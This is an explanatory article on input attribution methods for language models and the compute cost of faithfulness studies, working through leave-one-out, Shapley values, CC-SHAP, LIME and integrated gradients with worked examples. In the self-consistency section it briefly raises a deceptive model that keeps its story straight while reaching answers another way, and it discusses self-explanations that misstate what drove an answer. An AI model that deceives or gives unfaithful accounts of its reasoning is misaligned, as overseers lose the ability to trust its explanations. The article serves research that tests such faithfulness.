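# Input attribution for language models and the computing cost of large faithfulness studies

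## What input attribution measures and how its cost is counted

An input attribution is a set of scores that measure how much each part of a language model's input contributed to a given output. The parts can be words, sentences or paragraphs. Researchers use the scores to find out which document an answer is based on, or whether a model relied on a cue it should have ignored. They also use the scores to check whether a model's self-explanation, its stated reasons for an answer, matches the input words that led to that answer.

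That last use can require a lot of computation. The more careful attribution methods run the model hundreds of times for a single question, and Admoni, Amir and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning What LLMs Do and Say*, give the computing cost as the reason large studies of this kind have been missing. Without a common way of counting this computation, it is hard to judge whether it is what holds the research back, and the count depends on what a method measures.

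### One question, scored word by word

*Measuring Association Between Labels and Free-Text Rationales* (Wiegreffe, Marasović and Smith, 2020) includes this multiple-choice question: "While eating a hamburger with friends, what are people trying to do?" The choices are "have fun", "tasty" and "indigestion". The paper's model, a version of T5 trained to give an answer and a reason together, picked "have fun". Its reason was that "having fun is the only thing that people are trying to do".

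In an invented example, an attribution of that answer gives "friends" a score of 1.6, "hamburger" 0.4, "eating" 0.3, "people" 0.2, "with", "trying" and "do" 0.1 each, and every other word zero. What 1.6 means depends on what number the scores explain.

A language model works on tokens, which are words or fragments of words. At each position it computes a logit for every token in its vocabulary, a raw score with no fixed range, and then converts the logits into probabilities for the next token. The probability of a longer output is the product of its tokens' probabilities, each conditional on the prompt and on the tokens before it. Researchers usually take logarithms, which turn the product into a sum:

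$$\log P(y \mid x) = \sum_{t=1}^{n} \log P(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

Here $x$ is the prompt and $y$ is an output of $n$ tokens. If the model gives "have" a probability of 0.8 and then "fun" 0.95, the log-probability of the answer is −0.22 − 0.05 = −0.27, or a probability of 0.76. The same sum gives a single number for an explanation of 200 tokens, and an attribution can divide the credit for that number among the words of the prompt.

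### Two things that can be faithful

*Towards Faithful Model Explanation in NLP* (Lyu, Apidianaki and Callison-Burch, 2024), a survey of more than 110 explanation methods, calls an explanation faithful if it accurately reflects the reasoning process behind the model's prediction. The survey distinguishes this from plausibility, which is whether people find the explanation convincing. It also concedes that the field has no agreed formal definition of faithfulness, and that researchers tend to define it by whichever test they run.

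Some of the confusion comes from using "faithful" for both attributions and self-explanations. An attribution is faithful if its scores match the effect of each input part on the answer. For example, if "friends" scores 1.6 and "hamburger" 0.4, removing "friends" should change the answer more. A self-explanation is faithful if it names the factors that drove the answer. T5's explanation mentions neither the friends nor the hamburger. If "friends" did drive the answer, an attribution could report that faithfully even though T5's own explanation was unfaithful.

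Researchers first tested attributions by removing the words that an external method had marked as important and checking whether the prediction changed. According to *Are self-explanations from Large Language Models faithful?* (2024), later studies applied the same check to words that ChatGPT itself had picked out as important. A free-text reason is harder to test because it isn't a list of words to delete.

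Wiegreffe and colleagues avoided this problem by computing two attributions for each question, one for the answer and one for the explanation, assuming that input words that matter for one should matter for the other. They masked the 10, 20 or 30 per cent of tokens that scored highest for the explanation, retrained the model on the masked data and measured its accuracy on the answers. Accuracy fell further than when they masked tokens at random. The reverse test, from answer to explanation, was also positive on all three datasets. Parcalabescu and Frank (2023), in *On Measuring Faithfulness or Self-consistency of Natural Language Explanations*, suspect that loose thresholds helped the model pass.

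Parcalabescu and Frank kept the idea but compared the two sets of scores directly. They argue that an explanation can be faithful only if the inputs contribute similarly to the answer and the explanation, which is called self-consistency. They add that self-consistency is not sufficient, because a model could draw on the same words for both outputs and still process them quite differently. It may not be necessary either, because an explanation of why "indigestion" is wrong has to draw on that word, even if the word did little to produce the answer.

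Lyu and colleagues point out that the comparison assumes the attribution method is faithful. If the scores are wrong, a mismatch between answer and explanation may come from the method rather than the model. Wiegreffe and colleagues checked their scores before using them. This check matters more as researchers turn to methods that need less compute so they can cover more examples.

### Leaving out one part at a time

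The most direct way to score a part of the input is to remove it and run the model again. The leave-one-out score of part $i$ is

$$\mathrm{LOO}_i = f(x) - f(x_{\setminus i})$$

where $x_{\setminus i}$ is the input without part $i$ and $f$ is the number to explain. With the log-probability of the original output as $f$, which is the choice of Liu, Kandpal and Raffel (2024), in *AttriBoT*, this becomes

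$$\mathrm{LOO}_i = \log P(y \mid x) - \log P(y \mid x_{\setminus i})$$

The researcher keeps the model's original output $y$ fixed and measures how probable it is after removing a word from the input. If removing "friends" cuts the probability of "have fun" from 0.76 to 0.15, "friends" scores log 0.76 − log 0.15, or about 1.6. The researcher can remove a word by deleting it or by replacing it with something neutral, such as a padding token, and the two methods may give different scores.

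*When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers* (You, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) uses leave-one-out as the reference for judging faster methods because the score depends only on what the model computes, so two networks that compute the same function in different ways always get the same scores. This is an advantage, but it doesn't guarantee that the scores fully account for what mattered.

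Take a two-word film review, "superb, delightful", and a model that needs only one of the words to call it positive.

| Words left in | Probability of "positive" | Log-probability |
|---|---|---|
| both | 0.98 | −0.02 |
| "superb" only | 0.98 | −0.02 |
| "delightful" only | 0.98 | −0.02 |
| neither | 0.50 | −0.69 |

Removing either word alone doesn't change the log-probability, so both words score zero, the same as a comma, even though removing both lowers it by 0.67. *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences* (Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje, 2017) shows the same failure in a tiny network whose output levels off once the sum of its two inputs reaches 1. When both inputs are 1, the gradient is also zero, so a method based only on small changes misses their effect too. Shapley values, which average a part's effect over many combinations of the other parts, would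 give each of the two words 0.34.

Attribution scores can also add up to too much. Suppose a model multiplies three inputs, 2, 3 and 4, to get 24. Setting any one of them to zero reduces the output to zero, so each input scores 24. The scores total 72, three times the output they are supposed to explain.

Redundancy is common enough in real documents to matter. *One Fact, Many Places* (2026) tests models on six-page inputs in which a second page repeats the fact needed to answer the question. For 41 to 56 per cent of the tested items, masking one region makes it seem unnecessary, although removing every copy of the fact changes the answer. Every input contained a copy by design, so the figure measures how often the test fails when facts repeat, not how often facts repeat in real documents. *Semantic Cooperative Games for Contribution Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) reports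 that leave-one-out fails in the same way for whole agents, assigning them all zero when each has an identical clone.

### Deleting the top-scored parts

A deletion test checks an attribution by removing the highest-scored parts first and measuring how fast the output changes. DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *ERASER*, a benchmark of seven datasets, set out its two usual forms. Let $r$ be the set of tokens with the highest scores and $p_j$ the probability that the model gives to class $j$, its original prediction:

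$$\text{comprehensiveness} = p_j(x) - p_j(x \setminus r)$$

$$\text{sufficiency} = p_j(x) - p_j(r)$$

Comprehensiveness is the drop in the model's probability for its original prediction when the chosen tokens are removed, so a high score is good. Sufficiency is the drop when only the chosen tokens are kept, so a low score is good, despite the name. The film review shows why researchers want both measures. Choosing only "superb" gives an ideal sufficiency of zero but a poor comprehensiveness, also zero. Choosing both words keeps sufficiency at zero and raises comprehensiveness to 0.48.

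The result depends on how many tokens are removed, so DeYoung and colleagues also average the measures over cut-offs at the top 1, 5, 10, 20 and 50 per cent of tokens. They report the same averages for random scores. On e-SNLI, a dataset of short sentence pairs, the averaged comprehensiveness was 0.437 for LIME (a surrogate-model method), 0.180 for gradients, 0.105 for attention weights and 0.081 for random scores. On the long passages of BoolQ, none of these averages exceeded 0.028. The model performed poorly on BoolQ, and an attribution method can hardly find the decisive words if the model barely uses any.

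Generated text has no class to track, so *Learning to Attribute with Attention* (2025) measures how far the probability of the original response falls when the $k$ highest-scored sources are removed. A source is any input unit that receives a score. A companion measure, the linear datamodeling score, covers arbitrary sets of sources. It uses the sum of the scores in each set to predict the effect of removing that set, then reports the rank correlation between predicted and actual effects. A weakness of all these tests is that a text with gaps may lower the model's confidence simply because it reads strangely.

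### Where the scores come from

Gradient-based methods compute how sensitive the output is to tiny changes in the numbers that represent each token inside the model. Relevance propagation distributes the output's score backward through the layers until each input token has a share. Ablation-based methods run the model on inputs with parts removed. They include leave-one-out, Shapley values and surrogate models, which are simple, usually linear models fitted to predict how the language model responds to ablations. Attention-based methods read the weights that the model already computes to set how much it draws on each earlier token.

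These methods do not all measure the same thing. In *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026) object that attribution often captures local sensitivity, which need not match the effect of a change a person would care about. They work at Guide Labs, which builds models meant to be interpretable from the start, so they have a stake in this criticism. The film review still supports their objection, at least for plain gradients.

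### Counting passes

The cost of a study is a product of six factors:

$$\text{total cost} = \text{models} \times \text{datasets} \times \text{examples} \times \text{outputs per example} \times \text{passes per output} \times \text{cost of a pass}$$

The examples come from each dataset, and the researcher chooses which outputs to explain. For the hamburger question, there could be two outputs, the answer and the explanation, or six if the researcher samples five explanations. The attribution method determines the number of passes per output. Leave-one-out takes one pass for the full input and one more for each part, so the question's twelve words require 13 passes.

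A forward pass is one run of the model from input to output. Liu and colleagues use the standard approximation that a forward pass takes $2PT$ arithmetic operations for a model with $P$ parameters and an input of $T$ tokens, since each parameter is used in roughly one multiplication and one addition per token. A model with 8 billion parameters reading 200 tokens therefore needs about 3.2 trillion operations. The formula leaves out the operations that compare tokens with one another in the attention layers. These grow with the square of the input length, so the formula underestimates the computation needed for long inputs.

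A backward pass computes gradients from the output back to the input and takes roughly as much compute as two forward passes. That estimate comes from training, where half of the backward pass goes into gradients for the model's weights. Attribution can skip those, so the estimate is somewhat high. The difference hardly affects the comparison, because a simple gradient method needs only one forward and one backward pass, or about three forward passes' worth of compute, however many words it scores.

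Ablation scores the existing output under each altered prompt, which is much faster than having the model write a new output each time. The researcher appends the existing output to the prompt and runs the model once. No position can draw on later ones, so the position just before each output token yields the probability that the model would have given that token at that point. One forward pass produces all these probabilities in parallel, whereas writing is sequential because each new token becomes input for the next. The attribution explains the sum of the probabilities' logarithms.

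Longer inputs, though, increase both the number of passes and the length of each pass. If a document is split into $N$ sources of $T$ tokens each, leave-one-out runs $N$ passes, each reading the $N-1$ sources that remain. Liu and colleagues put the total at $2PTN(N-1)$ operations, so going from 10 sources to 100 takes 110 times as many operations.

A hypothetical study might test two 8-billion-parameter models on four datasets, with 1,000 examples from each, six outputs per example and 500 ablations per output. That makes 24 million forward passes. At 200 tokens per pass and a sustained 200 trillion operations per second, one graphics processor (GPU) would take about 107 hours to run them, which many university groups could manage. With 70-billion-parameter models, the same study would take 39 days on that GPU, though a model that size may not fit on it. If the inputs were also 4,000 tokens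 long, it would take more than two years.

Because the factors multiply, researchers can use the same amount of compute in very different ways. Parcalabescu and Frank compared 11 models on five tasks but used only 100 test examples, according to Admoni and colleagues. Admoni and colleagues covered over 85,000 answers and 428,000 explanations from two models.

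## Shapley values in a study of eleven models

Parcalabescu and Frank used only 100 examples per task because the tests in their study took so long to run. Their own measure, CC-SHAP, was one of the slower ones. They released it in 2023 and published the paper in 2024. CC-SHAP gives every input token two Shapley values, one for its contribution to the answer and one for its contribution to the explanation, and measures how similar the two sets are. Leave-one-out can give redundant words a score of zero, and its scores can add up to more than the input's total effect. Shapley values avoid both problems but need many more forward passes.

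### Averaging over every combination

Lloyd Shapley proposed the values in 1953, in game theory, as a way to divide the proceeds of cooperation among the players. In a prompt, the players are the tokens. Let $N$ be the set of all $p$ tokens, and let $v(S)$ be the number to explain, such as the probability of the answer, when only the tokens in $S$ are left in. The Shapley value of token $j$ is

$$\phi_j = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{j\}} \frac{|S|!\,(p-|S|-1)!}{p!}\,\bigl[v(S \cup \{j\}) - v(S)\bigr]$$

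The square bracket holds the difference that token $j$ makes when it joins the tokens in $S$. The fraction is the share of all possible orderings in which exactly those tokens come before $j$. A Shapley value is therefore a token's average effect over every order in which someone could assemble the prompt. (The formula that Parcalabescu and Frank print leaves out a factor of $p$, which would make every value $p$ times too large. The error cancels when they later divide the values by their total.)

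Shapley values are the only scores with all four of these properties:

- **Efficiency:** the values add up to the difference between the output for the full prompt and the output with no tokens.
- **Symmetry:** two tokens that make the same difference to every combination get the same value.
- **Dummy:** a token that never makes a difference gets zero.
- **Additivity:** the values for the sum of two outputs are the sums of the values for each.

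Suppose the hamburger question had only three tokens, "eating", "hamburger" and "friends", and the model gave these invented probabilities.

| Tokens left in | Probability of "have fun" |
|---|---|
| none | 0.20 |
| "eating" | 0.20 |
| "hamburger" | 0.08 |
| "friends" | 0.50 |
| "eating", "hamburger" | 0.14 |
| "eating", "friends" | 0.56 |
| "hamburger", "friends" | 0.62 |
| all three | 0.80 |

Three tokens have six orderings. "Friends" comes first in two of them and raises the probability by 0.30. In one ordering it follows only "eating" and adds 0.36, and in another it follows only "hamburger" and adds 0.54. In the last two it comes at the end and adds 0.66. The average is

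$$\phi_{\text{friends}} = \frac{2(0.30) + 0.36 + 0.54 + 2(0.66)}{6} = 0.47$$

The same calculation gives "eating" 0.08 and "hamburger" 0.05. The three values add up to 0.60, exactly the rise from 0.20 to 0.80. Leave-one-out would give 0.66, 0.18 and 0.24, a total of 1.08. "Hamburger" scores low because it makes "have fun" less likely on its own but more likely next to "friends".

### Sampling instead of enumerating

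The example needed the model's output for all eight subsets of three tokens. With $p$ tokens there are $2^p$ subsets, so a 60-token question has about $10^{18}$. At a thousand forward passes per second, evaluating them all would take 37 million years.

Researchers therefore estimate the values from a sample, usually with SHAP, a method and software library that Lundberg and Lee introduced in 2017. Parcalabescu and Frank draw $2p+1$ random subsets, or 121 for the 60-token question. That is a small sample compared with the minimum of a couple of hundred model calls given in *Old-School Interpretability for LLMs*, a Mindful Modeler newsletter article.

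One way to use $2p+1$ passes is to add the tokens one at a time in a random order and then remove them in the same order. Each token's score then comes from two comparisons. In the three-token example, this gives "friends" either 0.45 or 0.48, close to the true 0.47, but "hamburger" gets either 0.03 or 0.06. If the tokens were only added, "hamburger" could get anything from −0.12 to 0.24. The error is largest for tokens whose effect depends on which other tokens are present, and halving it takes about four times as many passes.

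Even with a larger sample, the researcher has to decide how to represent a missing token. SHAP's *Text to Multiclass Explanation*, an example that uses GPT-2, replaces masked tokens with an ellipsis. Many random subsets leave only scattered words between ellipses, so the Shapley values depend partly on how the model handles text that nobody would write.

### From token scores to one number

CC-SHAP turns these values into a consistency score in three steps. First, for each output token $t$, it divides every input token's Shapley value by the sum of their absolute values. The results, called contribution ratios, lie between −1 and 1, and a negative ratio means that the input token made the output token less likely. Second, it averages each input token's ratios over all $T$ tokens of the output. Third, it takes the cosine of the angle between the averages for the answer, $c^A$, and those for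 the explanation, $c^E$:

$$r_j^t = \frac{\phi_j^t}{\sum_i |\phi_i^t|} \qquad c_j = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} r_j^t \qquad \text{CC-SHAP} = \frac{\sum_j c_j^A\, c_j^E}{\lVert c^A \rVert\,\lVert c^E \rVert}$$

A score of 1 means the input tokens contributed in the same proportions to both outputs, 0 means the two patterns of contribution are unrelated, and −1 means they are opposite. The prompt for the explanation contains extra words, such as "Why did you choose (B)?", but the comparison covers only the tokens of the original question.

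If "have fun" is treated as a single token, the ratios for "eating", "hamburger" and "friends" are 0.13, 0.08 and 0.78. If the explanation has two tokens, the first with ratios of 0.3, 0.5 and 0.2 and the second with ratios of 0.3, −0.3 and 0.4, the averages are 0.3, 0.1 and 0.3, and CC-SHAP is 0.81. An explanation that drew mostly on "hamburger", with averages of 0.1, 0.8 and 0.1, would score 0.24.

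The example also shows that averaging can hide large effects. "Hamburger" strongly affected both explanation tokens, but the two effects nearly cancelled, so it looks unimportant. The first step has a drawback too, because it gives every output token the same weight, however little it depended on the question. Parcalabescu and Frank added a check for explanation tokens with almost no input contributions, which the division would otherwise inflate, and report that very few tokens needed it.

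### What the eleven models showed

Ten of the eleven models were base and chat versions of LLaMA 2 (7 and 13 billion parameters), Mistral (7 billion) and Falcon (7 and 40 billion). Chat versions are trained further to follow instructions. The eleventh model was GPT-2, which is much older and weaker. The five tasks were e-SNLI, ComVE, in which the model picks the sentence that goes against common sense, and three reasoning tasks on causes, ambiguous pronouns and logical deduction. Parcalabescu and Frank measured CC-SHAP for post-hoc explanations, which a model gives after its answer, and for chain-of-thought, which it writes before answering.

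Parcalabescu and Frank ran existing faithfulness tests on the same examples. They count eight tests but name seven. Two come from *Faithfulness Tests for Natural Language Explanations* (2023). The first inserts words that change the model's answer and checks whether the explanation mentions them. The second builds a new input from the stated reasons and checks whether the answer stays the same. The other five test chain-of-thought. The results below are the percentages of e-SNLI examples that passed each test. The second test from the 2023 paper is missing because they report it only for ComVE.

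| Test | An example passes if | LLaMA 2 7B | GPT-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counterfactual Edits | no inserted word changes the answer, or the explanation mentions the one that does | 65 | 58 |
| Biasing Features | a suggested answer doesn't sway the model, or its reasoning admits the influence | 1 | 100 |
| Early Answering | cutting the reasoning short changes the answer | 53 | 0 |
| Filler Tokens | replacing the reasoning with ellipses changes the answer | 57 | 0 |
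| Adding Mistakes | inserting an error into the reasoning changes the answer | 58 | 0 |
| Paraphrasing | rewording the reasoning leaves the answer unchanged | 47 | 100 |

GPT-2 hardly ever changes its answer in response to the edits in the five chain-of-thought tests, so it gets full marks on tests that count a stable answer as faithful and zero on those that count a changed answer as faithful. In the Counterfactual Edits test, however, inserting words into the question changed its answer in at least 42 per cent of the examples. LLaMA 2 7B's scores are less extreme, but someone who ran only one test could have reported almost any level of faithfulness up to 65 per cent, depending on the test.

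CC-SHAP averages ran from −0.37 to 0.35, so no model came close to full consistency on any task. Chat versions usually scored higher than their base versions. They did so in 28 of 30 comparisons across tasks and explanation types for LLaMA 2 and Mistral, but in only 11 of 20 for Falcon. Parcalabescu and Frank found no relationship between model size and self-consistency but did not rule one out. A later study of 75 models did find a size trend.

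Of the existing tests, Counterfactual Edits agreed with CC-SHAP most often, but not closely. The correlation between their results on individual examples was at least 0.10 in 23 of the 55 combinations of model and task, and never exceeded 0.42. With 100 examples per combination, many of the smaller correlations could be due to chance.

A high CC-SHAP score doesn't mean that an explanation is good. GPT-2's chain-of-thought on ComVE has the highest average in the study, 0.35. One ComVE question asks whether "Lobsters live in the ocean" or "Lobsters live in the mountains" goes against common sense. GPT-2's reasoning, which just repeated "What is the problem?" and "What is the solution?", scored 0.425. The reasoning from the chat version of Mistral, that lobsters are marine animals and so it isn't logical to put them in the mountains, scored 0.053. These scores aren't contradictory, because an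 explanation can be faithful without being plausible, but it is hard to see how GPT-2's two questions could identify the factors behind any answer.

Parcalabescu and Frank repeated the ComVE tests three times on seven models. Results from the existing tests varied considerably from run to run because the models sample their text at random and so write a different explanation each time. CC-SHAP results varied little, which the paper attributes to the input contributions staying nearly equal even when the wording changed.

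But stable averages don't rule out sampling error. If the errors in the answer's scores and in the explanation's scores are independent, they make the two patterns look less alike than they are. For example, if two sets of true scores are identical but the random error in each is as large as the scores, the cosine will be around 0.5 instead of 1. Averaging over more examples would make that figure more stable without bringing it closer to 1. Some of the low CC-SHAP scores could therefore come from using only $2p+1$ subsets. Rerunning a few dozen examples with ten times as many subsets would show how large this effect is.

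### Self-consistency rather than faithfulness

Parcalabescu and Frank argue that none of these tests, including their own, measures faithfulness. The existing tests change the input and check whether the outputs are still consistent, so they can show only that a model "keeps its story straight". A deceptive model could do that while reaching its answer in some other way. They compare the tests to a police officer questioning a suspect. An inconsistency exposes the suspect, but a consistent story may only mean that the officer hasn't yet asked the right question. People can't supply the correct verdicts on faithfulness either, because nobody understands how billions of parameters interact to produce an answer.

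I find that argument stronger than the evidence from disagreement that accompanies it.

The tests could disagree even if each measured one aspect of faithfulness well. Some examine text written before the answer and others examine text written after it. Some also give a higher score when the answer changes, while others do so when it stays the same.

Parcalabescu and Frank also claim that CC-SHAP needs no edits to the input and gets closer to a model's inner workings than the other tests. But masking tokens is a kind of edit, although nobody has to craft it. And the Shapley values, like leave-one-out scores, depend only on the model's outputs for the masked inputs, so CC-SHAP gives a more detailed record of the model's behaviour without examining its inner workings.

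### Where the four minutes go

CC-SHAP takes around four minutes per example. Running it on 100 examples per task, for five tasks and eleven models, means 5,500 runs, or about 15 days of machine time at that rate. Running all the tests for one model on one task took between 6 and 36 hours, so the 55 combinations of model and task took between 14 and 83 days. Four minutes must be a rough average, because 100 examples at that speed take 6.7 hours, longer than all the tests took for the fastest combination.

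The number of subsets doesn't explain the four minutes. Suppose the question has 60 tokens and scoring the answer and explanation means reading a total of 250 tokens per subset. By the $2PT$ formula, a GPU that sustains 200 trillion operations per second would process 121 subsets in about two seconds for a 7-billion-parameter model and about 12 seconds for a 40-billion-parameter model. Four minutes is 20 to 110 times as long as these estimates.

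The paper's statement on compute doesn't break the time down or name the hardware. One possible cause of the long running time is a separate set of ablations for each output token. For an explanation of 100 tokens, that would turn 121 passes into 12,100, which would take four minutes at 20 milliseconds each. The extra passes would be unnecessary, since a single pass gives the probabilities of all the output tokens. SHAP includes a component that scores existing text in this way, and its default batch size of 128 is enough to process all 121 subsets at once if they fit in memory. *CC SHAP VLM* (Parcalabescu and Frank, 2024), the code for a follow-up study of models that also read images, uses a modified copy of the SHAP library. If the original study used SHAP's scoring component, repeated ablations don't explain the running time.

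The number of passes also depends on the estimator. SHAP's *Text to Text Explanation* uses a different one, the partition explainer, which scores nested groups of tokens and need not use $2p+1$ passes.

The strongest evidence that the whole set-up was slow is the Paraphrasing test, which took three minutes per example without computing any attribution. In this test, a helper model only rewords part of the reasoning and the tested model writes the rest. If generating a few short pieces of text took three minutes, much of CC-SHAP's four minutes probably reflects the hardware and software rather than the computation that Shapley values require.

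Parcalabescu and Frank give two reasons why CC-SHAP is worth the computing time. First, it doesn't require anyone to judge whether an explanation mentions a certain idea, which is an unsolved problem and would also take computing time. Second, it shows which tokens the model used differently for the answer and the explanation, while a pass-or-fail result doesn't. The first reason holds however noisy the scores are, but the second depends on the accuracy of the scores for individual tokens.

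Using attention weights would have taken far less computation, since the model produces them anyway. Pârcălăbescu (2024) rejects them in *Measuring the Contributions of Vision and Text Modalities in Multimodal Transformers*, a doctoral thesis that includes this research, because a token with a low weight can still have a large effect. Attention weights also can't show that a token counted against an answer.

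Computing cost limited the number of examples in the study. Parcalabescu and Frank also decided against repeating every test on every model, because that would have been expensive and added little insight. They used only open models because companies charge for each call to a closed one, and because closed models often don't provide access to the logits that CC-SHAP needs.

Many research groups can spare fifteen days of machine time, especially if they can divide the work among several GPUs. SHAP is much harder to justify for a larger study. Admoni and colleagues later examined 428,000 explanations, which would have taken more than three years on one machine at four minutes each, and they replaced SHAP with a method that needs less computation.

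## Cheaper attribution for tens of thousands of explanations

Admoni and colleagues assembled the Post-hoc Self-Consistency Bank to study far more explanations than the CC-SHAP study could. The bank holds multiple-choice answers from two language models, five explanations of each answer, and attribution scores for all of them. An early version of the work used only LIME, a surrogate-model method. The version they published in July 2026 adds integrated gradients, and the two methods give different results about which explanations are self-consistent.

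### Fitting a linear model to random masks

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, designed LIME to explain any classifier without looking inside it. In one example, a classifier separated posts about Christianity from posts about atheism with 94 per cent accuracy. The LIME scores for one post showed that the classifier relied on words such as "Posting" and "Host", which have nothing to do with either subject. "Posting" appeared in 22 per cent of the training texts, and 99 per cent of those were in the atheism class.

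For a prompt, LIME works in four steps:

1. Draw a random mask, which keeps some tokens and replaces the rest with something neutral.
2. Run the model on the masked prompt and record the number to explain, such as the log-probability of the original answer.
3. Give the mask a weight, which is larger the closer the masked prompt is to the full one.
4. After many masks, fit a linear model that predicts the recorded numbers from the tokens that each mask kept. Each token's coefficient is its score.

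If $z_{kj}$ is 1 when mask $k$ keeps token $j$ and 0 otherwise, the fit chooses the coefficients $w$ that minimise

$$\sum_{k=1}^{N} e^{-D_k^2/\sigma^2}\,\Bigl[f(z_k) - w_0 - \sum_{j=1}^{p} w_j z_{kj}\Bigr]^2$$

Here $D_k$ is the distance between the masked prompt and the full one, and $\sigma$ sets how quickly the weights fall with distance. Ribeiro and colleagues also limit the number of words with non-zero coefficients so people can read the result.

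LIME's results depend on $\sigma$. The three-token hamburger question has only eight possible masks, so the fit can use all of them. The middle columns below show LIME with two kinds of weights. The narrow weights are 1 for the full prompt, 0.6 for a prompt missing one token, 0.06 for a prompt missing two, and 0 for the empty prompt.

| Token | Leave-one-out | LIME, narrow weights | LIME, equal weights | Shapley value |
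|---|---|---|---|---|
| "friends" | 0.66 | 0.61 | 0.47 | 0.47 |
| "eating" | 0.18 | 0.15 | 0.08 | 0.08 |
| "hamburger" | 0.24 | 0.19 | 0.05 | 0.05 |

LIME's results are close to leave-one-out with narrow weights and to the Shapley values with equal weights. Switching from narrow to equal weights moves "hamburger" from above "eating" to below it in the ranking, although the model is the same.

A real prompt has too many possible masks to try them all, so the scores also depend on which masks the researcher draws. Ribeiro and colleagues consider LIME fairly robust to this noise, but *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) warns that users shouldn't overlook the uncertainty in LIME's explanations. A linear model also can't represent the effect of tokens that matter only in combination. The researcher can at least detect this problem by checking how well the fitted model predicts the recorded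 outputs.

### Averaging gradients along a path

Gradient methods don't remove anything. The simplest one that produces a contribution is gradient × input, which multiplies each input value by the output's sensitivity to it:

$$x_i \,\frac{\partial f(x)}{\partial x_i}$$

For a linear model this is the coefficient times the value, which is exactly what the input contributes. For a neural network it can fail badly, as Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, show with a network that has a single input:

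$$f(x) = 1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(1 - x)$$

ReLU turns negative numbers into zero and leaves positive ones unchanged, so the output rises from 0 to 1 as $x$ goes from 0 to 1, then stays at 1. At $x = 2$ the curve is flat, so the gradient and the score are both zero, even though only $x$ could have raised the output. This problem, called saturation, can also occur when a language model is almost certain of its answer, because small changes to a decisive word then hardly change the answer's probability.

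Integrated gradients avoid the problem by averaging the gradient along a straight path from a baseline input $x'$ to the real input $x$:

$$\mathrm{IG}_i(x) = (x_i - x_i') \int_0^1 \frac{\partial f\bigl(x' + \alpha (x - x')\bigr)}{\partial x_i}\, d\alpha$$

In the example, take 0 as the baseline and measure the gradient at four points on the way to 2.

| Point on the path | 0.25 | 0.75 | 1.25 | 1.75 |
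|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The average is 0.5. Multiplying it by the distance of 2 gives a score of 1, the full change in the output. Integrated gradients always add up to $f(x) - f(x')$, a property that Sundararajan and colleagues call completeness. The computed sum is only approximate, because a computer replaces the integral with a finite number of steps. With 25 steps, the middle point in the example falls exactly on the bend in the curve, and the score is 0.96 or 1.04.

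Sundararajan and colleagues put the number of gradient calls at 20 to 300. According to *Global Explanations of Neural Networks* (2019), that is enough to get within 5 per cent of the integral. Admoni and colleagues used 25, which is near the bottom of the range, and the range comes from much smaller networks than theirs.

Text needs one more adjustment, since there is no such thing as half of "hamburger". The model turns each token into an embedding, a vector of 4,096 numbers in the larger of the two models in the bank, and those numbers can change gradually. Layer integrated gradients, as Captum, a library of attribution methods, defines them, score the inputs or outputs of a chosen layer. *Robust Attribution Regularization* (2019) derives such scores for intermediate layers from the fact that the method is an integral along a curve. Applied to the embeddings $e$ with $m$ steps, and summed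 over the numbers $d$ in each vector, this gives one score per token:

$$\phi_i = \sum_{d} (e_{i,d} - e'_{i,d})\,\frac{1}{m}\sum_{k=1}^{m} \frac{\partial f\bigl(e' + \tfrac{k}{m}(e - e')\bigr)}{\partial e_{i,d}}$$

The embeddings partway along the path may not correspond to any real word. LIME has a similar weakness, because removing or masking tokens can create unnatural inputs, according to Bau Lab's *Week 7*, a university course page. Both methods depend partly on how the model behaves on inputs that were not in its training data.

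### What the bank contains

Admoni and colleagues put 21,445 multiple-choice questions to two instruction-tuned Llama models, one with 8 billion parameters and one with 3 billion. The questions come from four datasets: ECQA (10,882 common-sense questions), ARC-Easy (5,197 science questions), ARC-Challenge (2,590 science questions) and CODAH (2,776 common-sense questions written to be hard for models).

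Admoni and colleagues had each model choose an answer, then showed it that answer and asked, "Why did you make that choice? Explain briefly". Each model wrote five explanations, which differ because the model samples its words at random. For the answer and each explanation, they attributed the log-probability of the whole text to the prompt tokens, ignoring formatting tokens. They used either LIME with 500 random masks, replacing masked tokens with padding tokens, or integrated gradients with 25 steps.

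Two models and 21,445 questions make 42,890 answers, half of the more than 85,000 that the paper reports. The larger figure counts each pair of model and question twice, once for LIME and once for integrated gradients, which gives 85,780 answers and 428,900 explanations. These totals include the 8-billion-parameter model on CODAH under integrated gradients, for which the main table has only dashes. Without that combination, the totals are 83,004 answers and 415,020 explanations.

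The double counting is partly justified, because the two halves of the bank contain different answers. Admoni and colleagues ran LIME on Unsloth, an optimised implementation of the models, and integrated gradients on Meta's original. They describe the differences in output as minor, but on ARC-Challenge the larger model answered 78 per cent of the questions correctly in the LIME half and 71 per cent in the integrated gradients half. A gap between the two methods' results may therefore partly reflect different texts.

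### Fewer steps but a higher cost

Each question requires six attributions per model, one for the answer and five for the explanations. LIME therefore takes

$$21{,}445 \times 2 \times 6 \times 500 \approx 129 \text{ million forward passes}$$

Integrated gradients use 25 steps instead of 500, for a total of about 6.4 million steps. Each step needs a forward and a backward pass, so the total is equivalent to 19 million forward passes. At 200 tokens per pass and 200 trillion operations per second, LIME would occupy one GPU for about 390 hours and integrated gradients for about 60 hours. If each pair of answer and explanation had needed four minutes, as in the CC-SHAP study, one attribution method would have taken roughly 14,300 hours, or almost 20 months.

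The actual times are close to the estimate for LIME. In an early version of the paper, Admoni and colleagues report about one minute per example on A100 GPUs, and hundreds of GPU hours for 23,290 examples. The two figures agree if the minute covers all six attributions. Each answer-explanation pair would then take about 20 seconds, a twelfth of the time CC-SHAP took.

The saving must come from the hardware and software rather than from LIME, although Admoni and colleagues describe LIME as trading some precision for efficiency. For a 60-token question, CC-SHAP would draw 121 subsets, while LIME drew 500 masks, about four times as many. Because LIME runs the model more often, it can only finish sooner if each run is faster. On the same set-up, SHAP with $2p+1$ subsets might well have needed less compute than LIME.

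Integrated gradients should take about a seventh as much compute as LIME, but Admoni and colleagues rank them between LIME and SHAP.

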